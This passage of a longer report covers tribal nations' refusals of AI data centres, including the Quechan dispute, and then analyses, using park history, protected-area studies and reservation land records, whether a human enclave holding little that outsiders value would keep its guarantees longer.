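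Most of the other refusals came within a few months. As of 1 May, Fitzpatrick knew of no tribe except the Seminole that had passed a law on AI data centres. Water was a common reason for refusing. The Hualapai Tribe in Arizona cited shortages on the Colorado River, according to KNAU's *Hualapai Tribe passes resolution opposing data center construction on the reservation* (2026). Ironcloud reported in *Data Center Near Yellowstone River Would Cause “Irreparable Harm,” Native Activist Says* (2026) that the Fort Peck Tribes in Montana had barred their officials from taking part in data centre projects.

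| Date | Tribe | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Muscogee (Creek) Nation, Oklahoma | Rejected a technology park on 5,570 acres zoned for farming and meat processing | Turtle Talk, Chen |
| March 2026 | Seminole Nation of Oklahoma | Moratorium, including on talks | Fitzpatrick |
| July 2026 | Kickapoo Tribe of Oklahoma | Formal opposition to data centres on its land | States Newsroom |
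| August 2026 | Cherokee Nation, Oklahoma | Ban on the largest data centres on tribally owned and trust land | States Newsroom |
| August 2026 | Hualapai Tribe, Arizona | Resolution against data centres on the reservation | KNAU |
| August 2026 | Fort Peck Tribes, Montana | Officials barred from data centre projects | Ironcloud |
| October 2026 | Cheyenne and Arapaho Tribes, Oklahoma | Three-year ban | Pablo |
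| October 2026 | Northern Cheyenne Tribe, Montana | Ban with no end date announced | Buffalo's Fire |

### The Quechan argue over $480 a month

The arguments for and against these data centres are clearest where tribal members disagree with their own council, as on the Quechan reservation. The reservation covers 45,000 acres along the Colorado River, where Arizona and California meet Mexico. In May 2026 the council announced that it was considering leasing nearly 1,000 acres for a 200-megawatt AI data centre and a solar farm. The San Diego investigative news site inewsource (2026) interviewed people on both sides.

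The council argued that the tribe needs another source of income because online gambling threatens the casino that funds it. It estimated that each adult would receive $480 a month, and each older member nearly $700. "It's about self-sufficiency," said Zion White, a council member. The council promised mechanical cooling to limit water use, and said it had chosen the least harmful of four locations.

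The tribe has about 4,000 members, so the payments would total roughly $20 million a year. A 200-megawatt site running all year would spend about $105 million on electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour, so the payments would equal about a fifth of the company's power bill. The plan to get 60 per cent of the power from the sun looks less realistic, because present-day solar farms covering all 1,000 acres would average 20 to 40 megawatts, far short of the 120 needed. Unless the 60 per cent refers only to sunny hours, the project would need several times as much tribal land or would have to burn more gas.

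Opponents did not think the money was worth it. Willie White, a former council member who is running for president of the tribe, said its people had too much pride to be desperate for $400 a month. The site lies beside the river, above a shallow water table, and five miles from a school and housing. Opponents also feared harm to creosote and other plants that matter to Quechan culture. White and an elder, Keeny Escalanti, pointed out that the Quechan have helped other tribes and environmental groups defend land elsewhere, including against a nuclear waste dump at Ward Valley. White said that building a data centre would make the Quechan hypocrites.

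Members also said the council had denied there was a project until they confronted it at a meeting. More than 150 people attended a later meeting, and White said nearly all of them opposed the plan. Opponents began a formal process to recall the tribe's president, Jonathan Koteen, who denied wrongdoing. The council said it had signed nothing, and Koteen promised a "hard 'no'" if the project went against the tribe's principles.

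Tribal members elsewhere have made similar arguments. The Caddo Nation in Oklahoma lost its casino in 2017, and its chair, Bobby Gonzalez, told Chen, "We're not poor. We're broke." The Caddo are talking with Colusa about a power plant for a data centre. The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, told the White House that tribal lands were the ideal place to build AI infrastructure. By contrast, Tracy Newkumet, a former Caddo council member, said she could live without a cellphone but not without water. Kernell said that "true wealth is the well-being of our families". Two Bulls calls the wave of projects "data colonialism" because outside companies are again seeking land and resources from communities that need income.

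The two sides also disagree about jobs. Eric Mahroum, who directs the Department of Energy's tribal energy office, told States Newsroom that data centres offer jobs to tribal members, though he warned that some companies want to take advantage of tribes. USET's *Tribal Concerns Regarding U.S. Data Center Expansion* (2026), slides from an association of southern and eastern tribes, lists limited long-term employment after construction as a typical feature of large data centres. A lease that guarantees a number of permanent jobs would give a tribe more certainty than either general claim.

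Supporters and opponents both appeal to self-rule, since a tribe exercises it by signing a lease or by refusing one. A tribe can refuse data centres and still use AI. Michael Running Wolf, a software engineer from the Northern Cheyenne reservation, uses AI to help revive Native languages and warns against rejecting the technology altogether. His projects can run on servers hundreds of miles away.

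### Projects just over the boundary

The Northern Cheyenne's ban does not cover projects near their reservation. Quantica Infrastructure plans a data centre campus on nearly eight square miles of ranchland near the town of Broadview, about 14 miles north-west of the Crow reservation, which adjoins the Northern Cheyenne's. In Hardin, at the Crow reservation's northern edge, workers are converting a former cryptocurrency mine into an AI data centre. The Crow Tribe has taken no official position. Two Bulls points out that Broadview is traditional territory of both tribes, but neither governs it now. If a campus there raised power prices on a shared grid, the Northern Cheyenne could pay more despite their ban.

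In autumn 2025, city officials in Page, Arizona, near the Glen Canyon Dam, agreed to sell 500 acres for $7 million to a company called Huntley, which intends to build a one-gigawatt data centre there. The site borders the LeChee Chapter, a local community of the Navajo Nation, which passed a resolution opposing the sale. The chapter's president, Irene Whitekiller, told States Newsroom that water is precious to the community, including for its ceremonies, and that a data centre would take a lot of it.

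Page and LeChee both draw drinking water from Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam. Evaporative cooling at the new site could use about 36 million litres a day, while dry cooling would use almost none. The choice matters a great deal to LeChee, but the chapter has no vote on it and had no say in the land's price. Infrastructure for a site that size costs at least $10 billion, so the land is less than a tenth of one per cent of the total. The company could have paid Page several times as much, or compensated the neighbours, without noticeably changing the project's cost.

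Microsoft has proposed a data centre in Fernley, Nevada, about ten minutes' drive from the Pyramid Lake Paiute reservation. The company says it wants to be a "good neighbor" in places where it builds. The Truckee River ends in Pyramid Lake, inside the reservation, so water consumed upstream never reaches the lake. A federal dam began diverting the river to farms around Fernley and Fallon in 1905, and the lake fell by more than 20 metres over the next six decades, although the tribe still held its shores. *Northern Nevada tribes speak out against data centers* (Fulwider, 2026) reports that tribal communities in northern Nevada have passed resolutions to ban data centres on their own homelands and have spoken out against projects elsewhere in the region.

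How much the Fernley project would add to that loss depends on its water source and cooling. Even small withdrawals can add up, because each developer and city decides separately. Tribes have some legal claim beyond their boundaries. Since 1908 American courts have held that setting aside a reservation also reserves water for it, which gives many tribes older rights than the towns upstream. Tribes can also use historic preservation law and formal consultation when a federal agency is involved. In May 2026 the Yakama Nation in Washington State sued to stop developers from building a clean energy project on ground it holds sacred, according to Chen. The project would power a data centre campus.

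Tribes do not control some of the projects within their reservations. In Oklahoma, the city of Sand Springs approved a Google data centre on the Osage reservation in February 2026. The developers still want the support of the Osage Minerals Council, which controls the oil and gas beneath 1.47 million acres. The Cherokee reservation covers about 7,000 square miles, but the Cherokee ban applies only to land that the nation owns or that the federal government holds in trust. The ban does not affect Google's existing data centres at Pryor, which are within the reservation.

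### How far the refusals have been tested

Tribes that refused data centres have so far kept them off their own land. But developers could build elsewhere, and under the decision rule for buying, taking or going elsewhere, a cheap substitute is enough to keep them away. They also want very little land. If all 160 proposals in Two Bulls' upper estimate were on trust land and each took 1,000 acres, they would cover less than 0.3 per cent of the roughly 56 million acres that the government holds in trust for tribes and their members.

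A much richer AI economy could make far larger offers. If the Quechan leased their whole reservation for $105,000 a hectare per year, the rent that thin-film solar panels might one day support, they would receive about $1.9 billion a year, or nearly $480,000 for each member. Members who scorned $480 a month might refuse that too, but no tribe has yet had to decide on such an offer. A deal would not need every member's agreement. A council resolution lasts only until a later council repeals it, and the Northern Cheyenne and Quechan cases show how quickly a council can lose its members' support.

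The federal government has so far encouraged tribes to accept data centres instead of compelling them. The Department of Energy offers tribes financial and technical help with data centre projects, and told them in a fact sheet that partnering with a developer holds "tremendous opportunity right now" (Department of Energy, 2026). President Trump has also ordered federal agencies to offer public land for data centres. The department chose 16 sites, none of them on tribal land. Whitekiller warned that tribal land could lose this separate treatment, because she thinks Trump does not respect its status. States Newsroom cites his July 2026 orders to redraw two national monuments in Utah, partly to allow mining, as an example of his willingness to change the rules for federal land. Removing a tribe's veto would probably take an act of Congress, and the federal government already holds the title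 to the land.

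## Whether an enclave with little of value is safer

Tribes that refused data centres have kept them out, but developers had plenty of other sites. This suggests that a human enclave could make its guarantee last longer by owning as little as possible that outsiders want.

The claim that an enclave with little of value is safer compares two enclaves with the same treaty, defences and neighbours, one of which holds less that outsiders could use. Value here means value to outsiders. A meadow where families have buried their dead for centuries may be priceless to them but worth nothing to a solar company. Safer means that the treaty lasts longer, which is a separate matter from how well people live under it.

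If AI-driven economies buy or take resources only when doing so is worth more to them than going elsewhere, an enclave with little of value is safer almost by definition. But such an enclave may also have less money, weaker defences and fewer allies, and its resources may become valuable later.

### American parks on "worthless" land

Alfred Runte's history *National Parks*, first published in 1979, argues that Congress protected scenery only where it saw nothing to mine, log, graze or farm. Senator John Conness introduced the Yosemite bill in 1864 by telling the Senate that the land was "for all public purposes worthless". When Congress debated Yellowstone in 1872, it relied on the geologist Ferdinand Hayden, who reported frost in every month of the year and thought valuable minerals unlikely. The Yellowstone law did not promise permanence, and Senator Lyman Trumbull pointed out that Congress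 could repeal it later "if it is in anybody's way".

Runte concluded that parks "must begin worthless and remain worthless to survive". From 1884, promoters repeatedly asked Congress for a railway across a corner of Yellowstone to carry gold ore from mines just outside the park. Congress always refused, but the mines never produced much, so nobody knows whether it would have refused a railway to a rich mine. In 1905 Congress removed a third of Yosemite, 542 square miles (1,400 square kilometres), because the land held timber, pasture and mineral claims. In partial compensation it added 113 square miles of high, rugged ground that surveyors had already found commercially useless.

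In a 1983 article also called *National Parks*, Richard Sellars objected that Runte had mistaken a sales pitch for a fact. Railways promoted parks because they expected to profit from tourists, and private developers would have paid a fortune for plots in Yosemite Valley. The park system also owns land on Wall Street and in central Philadelphia. Runte replied that Congress had meant natural resources, not real estate. He wrote that the country could survive without skyscrapers all over Central Park, but not without oil, timber, minerals and water power.

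Runte's narrower meaning is the relevant one for an enclave, since an AI-driven economy would have more use for ore and sunlight than for scenery. But some of Sellars's examples also concern resources. Preservationists defeated dams at Echo Park, Marble Canyon and the Grand Canyon, although the dams' supporters promised economic benefits to large regions. It helped that Congress had substitutes for the dams. The 1956 law that left out Echo Park approved Glen Canyon Dam elsewhere in the Colorado basin, and when Congress gave up the Grand Canyon dams in 1968, it let the government buy into a coal-fired power station.

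### Where governments protect land, and when they stop

Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, tested whether other countries also protect unwanted land. They divided 147 countries into one-kilometre squares and estimated, for each country, how well a square's terrain and location predicted whether it was protected. The table shows the number of countries where each feature was a statistically significant predictor.

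| Feature of the land | Countries where it mattered | More of it in protected areas | Less of it in protected areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness | 132 | 107 | 25 |
| Height | 140 | 88 | 52 |
| Distance from roads | 134 | 108 | 26 |
| Distance from cities | 140 | 107 | 33 |
| Unsuitability for farming | 132 | 76 | 56 |

The split on farming was close enough to be due to chance. Joppa and Pfaff then used the same features to estimate each square's likelihood of protection. The estimates averaged 24 per cent for squares inside protected areas and 8 per cent for squares outside. The most strictly protected areas were on even higher, steeper and more remote land than the other protected areas.

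These figures show where governments promise protection, but governments also withdraw it. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, 2019) lists 3,749 legal changes, made by 73 countries between 1892 and 2018, that loosened the rules in a protected area, shrank it or abolished it. Governments ended protection on about 520,000 square kilometres and weakened it on another 1.7 million. The land that lost protection entirely equalled roughly 2 per cent of the land protected at the time, which was about 22 million square kilometres, or nearly 15 per cent of the world's land.

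Of the protected-area cutbacks with a known cause, 62 per cent were for industrial-scale extraction or development, and 28 per cent were for local needs and land claims. In the tropics, governments were more likely to cut back protected areas that were large or close to population centres. Both findings fit the claim that an enclave with little of value is safer. But infrastructure accounted for 1,339 cutbacks, five times as many as mining, oil and gas together, so an enclave with nothing worth extracting can still be in the way of a road or a power line.

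The counts can mislead because a single law often changed many areas at once. In the United States, 186 of the 269 cutbacks came from a 2016 rule that let Native American tribes gather plants in parks but opened nothing to industry. Governments later reversed 24 per cent of all the cutbacks.

Some guarantees last a long time even on land that outsiders badly want. Golden Kroner and colleagues counted 114 failed proposals over 30 years to allow oil and gas development in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, before Congress approved it in 2017. The refuge's defenders had to defeat every proposal, because a single approval was enough to allow drilling.

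### Hills that hid people from slave raiders

*Ruggedness* (Nunn and Puga, 2012) studies a much harsher case, the slave trades that took more than 18 million people from Africa between 1400 and 1900, mostly through raids and kidnapping. Hills, caves and cliffs gave people places to hide and to watch for raiders.

Nunn and Puga measured how much the ground rises and falls between points about 900 metres apart, averaged this over each of 170 countries, and compared it with income per person in 2000. Outside Africa, rugged countries were poorer, because steep land makes farming, building and transport expensive. Africa was the only continent where they tended to be richer. Ruggedness alone explained almost 30 per cent of the variation in how many people slave traders took from each African country. Once Nunn and Puga accounted for those numbers, the African advantage disappeared. The advantage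 was largest in West Africa, where the slave trade was heaviest, and absent in North Africa, which the trade barely touched.

For an average African country, ruggedness one standard deviation higher meant that fewer people were enslaved, which led to an income of $2,531 per person instead of $1,784. That $747 gain doesn't include the everyday costs of steep land. Subtracting those, using Nunn and Puga's estimates, reduces the gain to only about $100.

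The protection that hills gave people from raiders is weaker evidence than it first appears that an enclave with little of value is safer. Raiders wanted people, who were as valuable to them in the hills as on the plains. The hills helped by making capture harder, and they would be a poorer defence against machines that can fly and see in the dark.

### Good farmland on American Indian reservations

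Reservations allow a closer comparison, because the same government made promises about good and bad land and broke many of them. Under the allotment policy, which split reservations into private plots, Indian lands shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to Downsizing Government's *Indian Lands, Indian Subsidies, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs*.

Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2020), in *Land quality, land rights, and indigenous poverty*, found that the government pushed hardest to divide reservations where the land was good. In a preliminary 2017 draft, Leonard and colleagues laid an 1885 map of reservations over soil and rainfall records to measure each one's share of prime farmland. They estimated that the government would have begun dividing a reservation made up entirely of prime land 26 years sooner than one with none, though this figure may have changed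 before publication.

The relationship between a reservation's share of prime land and its income is U-shaped. In the draft, reservations that were less than a third prime land had incomes about 16 per cent higher between 1970 and 2010 than those that were between one and two thirds prime, and reservations that were more than two thirds prime had incomes about 20 per cent higher. Incomes were lowest where about 44 per cent of the land was prime. In American counties, better land went with higher incomes across the whole range.

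The middle group did worst because the government started dividing its land late and stopped partway. Many plots stayed in federal trust, and their owners could not leave a plot to a single heir, so ownership split further with each generation. Leasing or developing one of these plots now requires the consent of many people and a federal agency. Tribes with the poorest land mostly escaped division and kept their own rules for using it.

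Of this evidence, the reservations come closest to testing the claim, and they support it. The poorest land was the most likely to stay undivided and in tribal hands. The high incomes on reservations with the best land don't show that a guarantee held, since much of that land had passed to outsiders.

### Promises that nobody tried to break

People may have kept poor land only because nobody tried to take it, in which case their survival there is not evidence that the treaty protecting them was strong. Suppose 100 treaties protect good land and 100 protect poor land. Outsiders try to take 40 of the good areas and 2 of the poor ones, and each treaty has an even chance of failing under pressure. On average, 20 enclaves on good land and one on poor land would fall. The treaties on poor land would look stronger because they failed one-twentieth as often, although all 200 were equally likely to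 fail under pressure.

Conservation researchers face this problem when they judge whether parks work. Joppa and Pfaff (2010), in *Global protected area impacts*, warn against just comparing protected land with unprotected land, because many parks are on steep ground far from markets that would probably have kept its vegetation anyway. A study of Costa Rica, listed on a Duke University website, corrected for location and found that parks prevented more clearing near the capital, near main roads and on gentler slopes.

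Legal protection therefore did the most good where people wanted the land. This weakens the case that poor land is safer in one respect, since promises about valuable land can evidently change what people do. Low demand did keep many people on their land, but an enclave can infer very little from a long, quiet history about what will happen when demand arrives.

### Deserts and granite valleys

Land that is worthless to farmers may suit machines well. Moravec expected companies that no longer needed human workers to move to cheaper sites, perhaps ones that people find "too hot, too cold, too dry", poisonous or remote. A desert has strong sunlight, few trees to clear and few neighbours to object. Solar panels and dry-cooled data centres need little water, and a cold climate cuts the cost of cooling.

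In the earlier example of solar rents, a solar company could pay $5,300 a year for a sunny hectare. On a cloudy hectare with half the sun, the same panels would bring in only $26,300 a year against costs of $47,300. If the sunny hectare is desert and the cloudy one is a wheat field, the solar company would prefer the desert and the farmer would prefer the wheat field.

Water storage caused a similar reversal inside Yosemite. John Muir, the naturalist who campaigned for the national park, wrote in 1890 that its high watershed was solid granite that would never support farming and was valuable only for its beauty. But one valley in the park, Hetch Hetchy, was an excellent site for a reservoir because it had a flat floor, steep rock walls and a narrow outlet. San Francisco wanted the water, and in 1913 Congress allowed the city to build a dam. The valley has been under water since 1923. The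 land was the same as in 1890, but a growing city had found a use for it. In the second edition of his book, Runte acknowledged that Congress's idea of what was worthless had changed over time.

How long poor land would stay unwanted depends mostly on how fast the outside economy grows. The table shows when solar builders would have filled each share of the world's land if they started from today's 18 terawatts, used thin film that yields the same on every site, and filled the most convenient sites first.

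| Land filled so far | Energy use doubles every 6 months | Every 1.1 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 per cent | 10 months | 2 years | 35 years |
| Best 10 per cent | 2.5 years | 5.6 years | 101 years |
| Best half | 3.7 years | 8.1 years | 148 years |
| All but the worst 10 per cent | 4.1 years | 9.1 years | 165 years |

With a doubling time of 20 years, which roughly matches today's growth in electricity demand, an enclave in the worst tenth of the world's land would be left alone for 64 years after the best tenth had filled. In an economy that doubled every 1.1 years, that delay would be only three and a half years.

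An asset can also lose value, as a dam site or a grid connection would once the economy used a petawatt of power. Nobody founding an enclave today could be sure which of its assets outsiders would want in 30 years.

### Little to take, and little to defend it with

Poor enclaves may be cheap to seize, but the cost of seizing them matters only in relation to what outsiders would gain. Part of that cost is fixed, such as lawyers, troops and lost reputation. Another part grows with the value of the asset, because richer holders can pay for better defences. If F is the fixed cost, d the extra cost as a share of the value V, and k, as before, the share of the value that survives a seizure, then taking the asset pays when

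kV > F + dV, or V > F ÷ (k − d)

With a fixed cost F of $1 billion, k at 0.95 and d at 0.25, seizing an enclave's resources is profitable only if they are worth more than about $1.4 billion. An enclave with less than that is safe even if outsiders have no substitute. But if robots cut the fixed cost to $100 million, the threshold falls to about $140 million. The valley's sunny land is worth $5.3 billion for solar panels, which is above both thresholds, so its safety depends on cheap land being available elsewhere.

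Under the formula, an enclave is also safe if d is larger than k, because seizure is then never worthwhile, however valuable the asset is. A rich enclave might achieve this by spending heavily on defence, or by ensuring that an invader would gain very little of use.

Valuable resources can also attract defenders. Moravec used the oil-rich Gulf states as models of a population that lives well without much work, and he thought only poorer neighbours threatened their stability. Iraq had invaded one of them, Kuwait, in 1990, largely over oil and debt. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out within seven months, partly because its members did not want Iraq to control so much of the world's oil. Without oil, Kuwait might never have been invaded, but if it had been, it might have waited much longer for help.

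Poor enclaves have less to bargain with in peacetime too. The Colusa tribe could negotiate a share of a developer's revenue because it had its own electricity supply. A community with nothing to sell has no such leverage, and it cannot easily pay for lawyers, inspectors or representatives in the outside government's capital.

### What poverty does to the people inside

If an enclave's guarantee lasts because its land is poor, the people it protects may be poor too. In Nunn and Puga's results for countries outside Africa, income is about 18 per cent lower for each extra point of ruggedness. The Netherlands scores almost 0, Italy about 2.5 and Lesotho, one of the most rugged countries, 6.2. Nunn and Puga also cite guidance from the Food and Agriculture Organization that farming often fails to cover its costs on slopes steeper than 2 degrees.

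People in an enclave that cannot grow its own food could go hungry even if the guarantee held, because they would have to buy food in markets where solar companies are bidding for cropland. If the valley imported half its food, the rise in cropland rents worked out earlier would add about $480 a year to each person's food bill with present-day solar farms, and more than $10,000 with thin film.

Poverty also lowers the price at which people will sell. The Quechan council was willing to consider a data centre for $480 a month per adult, an offer that people who live comfortably could more easily refuse.

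People on poor land are not always poor, as the reservations with the least prime farmland show. But after Leonard and colleagues (2018) accounted for divided ownership, better land was associated with higher incomes. They concluded that bad institutions and bad land had both contributed to poverty.

This is a strong objection to choosing barren land, but it doesn't apply to land that people can use and machines can't. A cloudy, mild, well-watered valley with good soil and no ore could feed its inhabitants. In the rent example, a farmer there could make a profit of $500 a hectare, while a solar company couldn't afford any rent. The protection would weaken as electricity grew scarcer. Once the price of electricity rose from $60 to about $108 per megawatt-hour, panels on the cloudy land would break even, and solar companies would begin to bid for it.

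### Four ways to design an enclave

A poor, remote enclave holds little that outsiders want and sells almost nothing. A rich, defended enclave has a valuable resource, such as copper or sunny land, refuses to sell it and spends heavily on protection. A rich enclave with shared revenue lets outsiders use its resource and divides the income among its people and perhaps its neighbours. A mixed enclave keeps its own food, water and power on land of little use to machines, and leases out one modest asset for cash. The ratings below are judgements.

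| Design | Outbidding | Taxing | Taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and remote | High, because it imports a lot and has no rent | Low at first, but high once outsiders want the land | Low while the land is worth less than the fixed cost of seizing it |
| Rich and defended | Moderate, because defence uses up money | High if an outside government can tax the land, because it earns no rent | High unless defence costs outsiders more than a substitute would |
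| Rich with shared revenue | Low if rents rise with prices | Low, because rent can pay the tax | Moderate, because a deal is cheaper than force for now |
| Deliberately mixed | Low, because it grows its own food | Low if it leases enough land | Low to moderate, because there is less to gain |

The tax column follows from the earlier example, in which a 1 per cent tax on a hectare came to a fifth of the rent it could earn. An enclave whose land is all of similar quality could therefore pay its whole land tax by leasing out a fifth of its land. That share stays the same if rents rise, because the tax rises in proportion. At a 2 per cent tax the enclave would have to lease out two fifths of its land, and at 5 per cent all of it.

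The designs would also fare differently if robots cut the cost of seizing any enclave by four fifths. Seizing a poor enclave worth $500 million would cost $200 million instead of $1 billion, so outsiders with no cheaper substitute would take it. A rich enclave might have protected its $20 billion copper deposit by making seizure cost $15 billion when mining elsewhere cost $12 billion. Seizure would now cost $3 billion, and its people could lose the copper without payment. A revenue-sharing enclave whose copper had cost $5 billion to seize, as in the earlier example, could now charge at most $1 billion for it, but outsiders would still have a reason to pay instead of fighting.

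Sharing revenue works better for sunlight than for copper because a solar lease leaves the ground in place and can bring in rent indefinitely, whereas a mine pays once for each tonne and leaves a pit. The enclave also has to keep its terms reasonable. Moravec warned that tribes taxing robot companies too heavily would drive them away and lose the revenue.

Switzerland, his other model of a comfortable future, seems to show that an enclave can be rich and stay safe by defending itself. It has been at peace for centuries, apart from a brief interruption by Napoleon. But much of its wealth has been in skilled people and trusted institutions, which helped protect it. That protection would fade with full automation, and an enclave rich in ore would never have had it.

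The mixed design has the lowest exposure, mainly because its people depend less on outside markets and its land is worth less to anyone who seizes it. A company that leases land from the enclave would also have a reason to defend the guarantee, since its lease would be worthless if a rival took the territory. But the design requires suitable land, such as a cloudy valley with good soil and no ore, which a group that has yet to settle can look for. People who already live on a copper deposit can only defend it, share the income or move away.
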